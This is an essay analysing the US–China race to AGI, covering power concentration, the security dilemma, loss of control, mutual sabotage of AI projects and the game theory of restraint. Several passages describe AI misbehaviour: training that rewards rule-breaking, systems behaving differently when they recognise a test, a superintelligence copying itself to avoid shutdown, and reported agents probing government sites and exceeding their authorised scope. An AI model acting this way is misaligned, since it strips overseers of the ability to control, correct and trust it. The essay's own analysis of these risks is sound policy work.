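In the online forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, someone who is neither American nor Chinese asked what life would be like for non-citizens if either government controlled AGI. Several people mentioned America's courts, free press and elections. If the first years of AGI went badly, Americans might have a couple of chances to change direction before the arrangements became permanent, while the Chinese might have none. The world would also be less likely to hear about reckless decisions in China, where the government suppressed information about the origins of Covid.

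Others expected China to share the wealth from AGI more fairly than the United States, because American inequality has grown for decades. This is far from certain. Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity", but he also opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give households money during downturns. American politics might change quickly if AGI took away most voters' jobs, since those voters could elect a government that promised to share the proceeds.

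Foreigners can't vote in American elections, however. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 essay by a citizen of an American ally, concludes that a Chinese victory "wouldn't be much worse". It cites a Gallup poll in which both countries had negative net approval around the world. In the discussion below the essay, the writer imagines the United States automating its sanctions, which it has already used against officials of the International Criminal Court and Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert. Such sanctions can make it hard to use a bank, and their targets can't vote out the government that imposed them. Even allies have reason to worry, since Donald Trump refused in January 2025 to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark.

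An AGI that obeyed its owner would also give enormous power to whoever was in office when it arrived. One reader of the essay thinks it naive to expect democracy to be in control at that point, because presidents too have sought power all their lives. A president with an army of machines could worry less about soldiers refusing an illegal order. So how much safer American dominance would be depends on whether Congress, the courts and elections could still restrain a president whom AI had made much stronger.

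A check that might fail is still better than none. Suppose American leaders have a 30 per cent chance of making their power permanent if they get the opportunity, and Chinese leaders 70 per cent. A Brazilian should then prefer American dominance but fear both, and might prefer that neither country got the opportunity. A participant in the *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* discussion points out that people rarely face a choice between American AGI and Chinese AGI. They are more likely to influence whether China gets it three to six months after the United States or six to 12.

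### A very long future under the party

If China gained a decisive advantage and kept it, a utilitarian, who judges the future by how well everyone's life goes, might find the result less terrible than most people expect. This argument assumes that Chinese leaders can control a superintelligence, which is a separate question. It also assumes that trillions of people, perhaps including conscious computer programs, will eventually live under their rule, and that democracy, human rights and diversity matter only to the extent that they improve lives.

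On these assumptions, today's persecution hardly affects the total. The roughly 12 million Uyghurs would be about one in 80,000 among a trillion people. The great majority of future people might be culturally Han Chinese, because the party had forced minorities to assimilate or left them out when it settled other planets. Repression might also ease, because the party's leaders would have less reason to punish speech if everyone knew that nobody could overthrow them and tiny drones could stop anyone who turned violent. Central planning produced a famine in the Great Leap Forward, but a superintelligence might avoid such blunders. The average person might therefore live fairly well.

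Several of these steps are doubtful. Dictatorships have rarely relaxed just because they felt secure, and the freedom to criticise a government that nobody can change may not be worth much. The calculation also seems perverse, since the minorities would count for little partly because the party had destroyed their cultures. And a government deciding how hard to compete with China has duties to people alive now. If the Taiwanese lost their freedom, good lives for a trillion strangers would not compensate them.

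The utilitarian might still prefer American dominance, because a comfortable future could be much worse than the best one. People have changed their minds about slavery, the rights of women and the treatment of animals, and they may still be making other serious mistakes. An open society is more likely to discover them than one in which a few party leaders decide which ideas are acceptable.

The problem seems to be the Communist Party's monopoly on power rather than Chinese values. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone in the fifth century BC. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. Some people say that moral progress comes mainly from the West, and they might cite the fact that Americans give 1.44 per cent of GDP to charity and the Chinese 0.03 per cent. But this comparison doesn't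 separate the effects of culture from those of wealth and government.

An open society also has more ways to go wrong. Groups with cruel beliefs might settle somewhere remote with vast computing power and live by their own rules. To see how much this matters, suppose a comfortable future has a value of 100, the best possible future 1,000 and a terrible one -1,000. The chances in the table are invented.

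| Who shapes the future | Best | Comfortable | Terrible | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 1% | 99% | 0% | 109 |
| Open society | 10% | 90% | 0% | 190 |
| Open society, some risk | 10% | 85% | 5% | 135 |
| Open society, more risk | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80 |

The open society is better unless its chance of a terrible future exceeds the party's by more than about 7 percentage points. Nobody can estimate these chances with any confidence, but the example shows that the utilitarian comparison depends mostly on the best and worst futures, and very little on whether the party's average subject would be comfortable.

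### Would abundance make rulers harmless?

Scott Alexander is even less worried about who would rule such a future. In a footnote to the Astral Codex Ten post that compares AI to cars, he imagines that AI has caused a singularity, a burst of progress worth thousands of years, and that someone controls the result. He argues that Xi put the Uyghurs in camps because he was afraid they would revolt. Xi would not have that reason if he controlled such technology, because nobody could revolt against him. A ruler would also have little reason to take what others had, because there would be enough star systems for everyone. Alexander assumes that the ruler is "not actively a sadist". He admits that his argument depends heavily on this condition, but he thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet it.

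The condition is too weak, because rulers also oppress people for what they believe is their own good. In 2021 China limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week and told broadcasters to stop showing men it considered effeminate. The party did not make these rules because it feared being overthrown, and it probably did not think they were cruel. A ruler with unlimited technology could enforce such rules on everyone all the time. To be harmless, he would also have to be willing to let people live in ways he despised, and few people who fight their way to the top of a government are willing to do that.

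Some things would also remain scarce. Alexander himself expects people to care who gets the star systems nearest to Earth. A ruler may want obedience or admiration from other people, which no machine can produce.

If rulers still died and had successors, the weaker country would need every one of them not to be cruel. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being cruel, the chance that none of 20 rulers would be cruel is only about 36 per cent. In the past, cruel rulers could lose wars or their generals could overthrow them, but a ruler with advanced AI might be impossible to remove.

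Cruelty may not be rare. In an online survey, about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 per cent of Americans consistently supported making some people suffer unbearable pain forever. People answer such surveys carelessly, and the researchers had to discard many responses. The questions were about people who deserved to suffer, so those who said yes presumably thought of themselves as just, not sadistic. A ruler who agreed with them might believe he passed Alexander's test.

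Alexander later seemed more concerned about who would rule. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he accepts that anyone who expects superintelligence should care a great deal about whether "the free world" builds it before China does. This later view fits better with the fact that abundance would take time to arrive. A government that had just taken the lead would still have rivals abroad and opponents at home, so it would have the same reasons to oppress people as governments have today, and its much better AI would make oppression easier.

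## Can trying to stay ahead cost more than falling behind?

Trying to stay ahead could start a war or produce an AI system that nobody controls. Either could be worse than coming second, even though it seems sensible to keep the worst rulers from getting advanced AI first.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists speak of a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The others respond in kind, and the first state may end up in more danger than if it had done nothing. This can happen even if no government wants a war. The problem is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI can make that difficult, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can also find them in a rival's.

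Fear of falling behind can start this process even when the fear is mistaken. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles. Satellite pictures soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, and caused the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

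Satellites could count missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count and that tests of it are imprecise, so two governments are likely to disagree about which of them is ahead. They may also disagree about what a policy is for. Amodei considers it prudent to slow American companies down while using chip controls to protect their lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times saw this as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony".

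### Losing the race, or losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: China could overtake it, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI altogether.

They doubt that China is racing at present. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. This is weak evidence, since a government with a secret programme wouldn't announce it. But if they are right, an American race could prompt China to start racing too. Suppose China has a 5 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first if both countries carry on as they are. An American crash programme might reduce that to 2 per cent if China ignored it, but raise it to 20 per cent if China copied it.

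People could lose control of AI systems because of how developers train them. Developers reward a system for its results, but the reward only roughly matches what they want. If the system can get a high score by breaking a rule, training may teach it to break the rule. Developers can see what the system does but mostly can't see why, so good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it. The best systems can often recognise a test, and sometimes behave differently when they do.

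A superintelligence with the wrong goal could harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking compared people in that situation to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project. The superintelligence's owner might not be able to switch it off. It could achieve almost no goal while switched off, so it would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere or persuade its owner to leave it running.

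Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But a system might seek power without getting it, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of disaster.

A race would leave less time and money for safety research, and secrecy would stop outsiders from checking the results. The least cautious developer might also decide what happens to everyone. Suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is then about 40 per cent.

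An escaped superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, whichever country was in the lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether the rest of the world can have a say if the two powers set the pace. Brazilians, for example, would share the danger of a race that Brazil had no chance of winning.

### Why a country might attack early

In Fearon's bargaining model, a declining state may start a preventive war because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. An AI race could give a trailing country the same motive, since its best chance of stopping the leader comes before the leader's system is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but did not do so.

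If a state that is behind waits before attacking the leader's AI project, it gets better evidence of the danger, but the project becomes harder to stop. Suppose the state values its independence at 1,000, and the expected harm to it from attacking the leader's data centres is 80, including the risk of a wider war. Today it sees a 10 per cent chance that the project will end its independence, and an attack has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project. The expected benefit of attacking is 60, which is less than the harm, so the state should wait. A year later the danger has risen to 50 per cent, but the leader has spread the project over more sites and an attack has only a 20 per cent chance of success. The expected benefit is now 100, so the state should attack. If the leader had reduced the chance of success to 10 per cent, the expected benefit would be only 50 and it would be too late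 to attack.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. An attack might not end the programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Americans who think China would never take such a risk might consider what Congress would demand if China were ahead and American spies reported that its AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

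### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would sabotage an AI project long before they went to war over it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project. Every state expects this, so none tries. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers.

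The rivals would begin by spying. Then they might bribe or blackmail an insider to tamper with the training data, or hack the data centre so that its chips failed more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack the cooling system or a nearby power station, and as a last resort they could fire missiles at the data centre. Building it underground would be very expensive, could take three to five times as long, and wouldn't keep out a disloyal employee.

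To stop sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They also want large data centres built far from cities and opened to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that could report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

The rivals would have to find out in time which project was dangerous. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, because at most companies a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. That may be true today, but a government project that expected sabotage would probably take more care. A better training method might also let a country use a small data centre for work that once required a huge one.

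Another weakness of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that it can be hard to tell from an ordinary fault. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for saboteurs. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the problem and carry on, without learning that its rival has set a limit. It may also mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

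It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival has superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about fully autonomous AI research. But a laboratory where AI did 95 per cent of the research might be nearly as dangerous, and its rivals could argue for years about whether it had reached 95 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count defining thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems", which have no final solution.

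Finally, sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A state that relied on sabotage might have to repeat it. If each attack had a 10 per cent chance of starting a wider conflict, five attacks would together have a 41 per cent chance. The threat of sabotage might still discourage a state from openly rushing for a monopoly, but it seems less likely to stop gradual progress that never gives rivals an obvious moment to act.

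### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind such a race also make it self-defeating, but doesn't try to show that those assumptions are true. Bauschard similarly asks Amodei why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it.

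People who want to race to superintelligence assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman reply that China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. A system that could defeat every army could also destroy its owner if it escaped. Both conclusions follow only if one accepts the assumption. A government that wants a lead of a few months to repair its software isn't seeking superintelligence and gives China much less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

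Katzke and Futerman also argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, because other countries could copy gradual improvements or intervene. But sudden improvement would leave little time to check whether existing safety methods still worked. This is a good reason to think that loss of control is more likely if the racers are right about the speed of progress, but it doesn't show that loss of control is likely. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on its probability, yet later conclude that it is high. If controlling AI turned out to be easy, sudden progress might raise the risk from, for example, 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and a government might accept that.

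The case for racing also assumes that governments understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman infer that if China didn't understand this, it wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. Their inference overlooks the possibility that China might change its mind later. In his Astral Codex Ten post about safety and the race with China, Scott Alexander writes that the Chinese "don't really believe" in superintelligence. He thinks they plan to stay a year or two behind in models while putting AI into robots, drones and factories. An American government might hope to finish before China noticed the danger, but it would have to work quietly, and a president undermines that by telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins."

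If China can steal the results of American AI research, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the original Manhattan Project, the United States gains little from the race, but if it can't, China has more reason to attack. China might also steal enough to stay a few months behind and never feel desperate, but then the American lead probably wouldn't be decisive.

Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of its system, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. According to Kumari, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, names the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two main risks of AI. Racing makes such concentration harder to prevent, because a government working fast and in secret would leave Congress and the public little time to object.

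### How much trust would a deal need?

Some people accept all this and still think a race is inevitable, because each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a trust dilemma instead, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

To adapt their example, suppose each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Inspections could therefore be quite unreliable and still give each country enough confidence to hold back.

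But the answer depends heavily on what happens to a country that holds back alone. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone is worth −20 instead of 0, and racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, each country must be more than 95 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Both would still prefer a deal, but the inspections would have to be almost perfect.

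Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites could see. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or a way to train one system across many sites, would make cheating easier. Inspectors who saw enough to rule out cheating might also learn things that would help their own government plan an attack.

### Who would be more careful?

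Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead was that Chinese projects would take less care. In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says the danger depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He denies that AI development is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds the system.

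Chinese developers do seem to put less effort into safety work than American ones. They also publish many of their models, and nobody can withdraw a published model if it turns out to be dangerous. A Chinese engineer who saw a problem would take a serious risk by telling the public. The operators on duty when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 didn't know about a flaw in that type of reactor that Soviet designers had known about for years.

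On the other hand, the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that it couldn't control would be a rival. The party can order a company to stop without passing a law or winning a lawsuit. It has also been willing to slow AI down for other reasons, turning away Nvidia's H200 chips to help Chinese chipmakers and publicising court rulings that protect workers whose jobs AI can do. So it might well accept a delay to protect itself. But its officials would first have to notice the danger, and their subordinates might be afraid to report it.

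The worst known incidents of 2026 happened at American companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that within six to 12 months, more powerful versions of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. American companies have also shown that they can hold back. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September the company paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

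These pauses are stronger evidence that American companies will stop after something has gone wrong than that they would stop beforehand, while a rival was catching up. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The comparison with China is difficult because American companies have the most capable systems, so they are likely to meet dangerous behaviour first, and they publish reports about it, while Chinese companies may have had accidents that nobody outside China knows about. In one test of open models, a Chinese model deceived least often, about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 47 and 59 per cent for the two American models. But both American models were small ones that OpenAI had released a year earlier, so the results are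 weak evidence about either country's best systems. The record somewhat supports Amodei's view that care makes a difference, but it doesn't justify much confidence that an American superintelligence would be safer than a Chinese one.

### When does racing pay?

Racing to stay ahead in AI may make a rival's dominance less likely, but it may also make a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or loss of control over AI, more likely. Racing is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm from a rival's dominance by more than it increases the expected harm from catastrophe, where expected harm is the chance of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do.

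Suppose racing reduces the chance of rival dominance by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 2 points. Racing is then worthwhile only if catastrophe is less than ten times as bad as rival dominance. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Fall in chance of rival dominance | Rise in chance of catastrophe | Racing pays if catastrophe is less than |
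|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2 points | 10 times as bad |
| 20 points | 10 points | 2 times as bad |
| 5 points | 2 points | 2.5 times as bad |

If a rival's dominance would make a country lose some allies and a few per cent of its income, the death of everyone in the country would be far more than ten times as bad, so racing would be a mistake at any of these odds. If dominance means permanent subjection, people disagree about how many times as bad everyone's death would be. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials who think this way might accept a greater than 10 per cent risk of losing control.

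The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he and his colleagues considered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, he set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The 2 percentage points in the example are nearly 7,000 times that.

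According to an article from the Lowy Institute, the present situation is a "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The article's argument is that it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares that risk while only the winner gets the prize. But a government has to count its own citizens' deaths even if everyone else would die too, so the argument works only if the risk would be just as large without that government's participation.

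### If only one side holds back

The best reply from those who favor racing is that dropping out might remove only a small part of the risk. Suppose that if the United States dropped out, China would still have a 60 per cent chance of building superintelligence and, if it succeeded, a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The risk of catastrophe would then be 6 per cent, compared with perhaps 8 per cent if both countries raced. American restraint would remove only 2 percentage points of risk, and Americans would have given up most of their influence over the remaining 6.

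Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how much this matters. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it and causing human extinction. If the United States stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one instead and either loses control, with the same result, or dominates the United States. If the whole 20 per cent is Chinese dominance, the United States should stop as long as extinction is more than twice as bad as dominance. But if half of it is China losing control, stopping leaves the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and adds a 10 per cent risk of Chinese dominance, so the United States should build the system however bad extinction is.

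Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that racing could make everyone safer, because the United States could use part of a healthy lead for extra safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would want to use its lead this way. The Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

The American lead may also be too short to allow a long slowdown. The Indian Express quotes Amodei's hope that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two", but most estimates put China four to eight months behind. Without Chinese cooperation or a larger lead, the United States couldn't slow down for that long and stay ahead. It might lose less ground than these figures suggest, however, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to copy.

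An American victory wouldn't remove the risk from Chinese AI either. If the United States built a safe superintelligence first, China might still lose control of its own system while hurrying to catch up. A Chinese system that could disrupt America's nuclear command network even occasionally would be dangerous, no matter how much better the American system was. The United States would have to stop China from ever building such a system, or reach the kind of agreement that could have made the race unnecessary.

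Governments can also reduce the risk without giving up the lead. Alexander estimates that the American safety laws he examined would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and that the next ones campaigners want would add about another 1 per cent. If the United States could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best, the laws would reduce that to about 9.8 times. He thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, so the United States would lose about three to six days. A two-week pause would shorten the lead by more than that, but would leave most of it intact.

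Some safety work makes sense even if the other side does nothing in return. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch could have killed Americans. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods of controlling AI for the same reason. But a method that makes a system obey its owner might also make it more useful as a weapon, so a government would have to decide which discoveries it could safely share.
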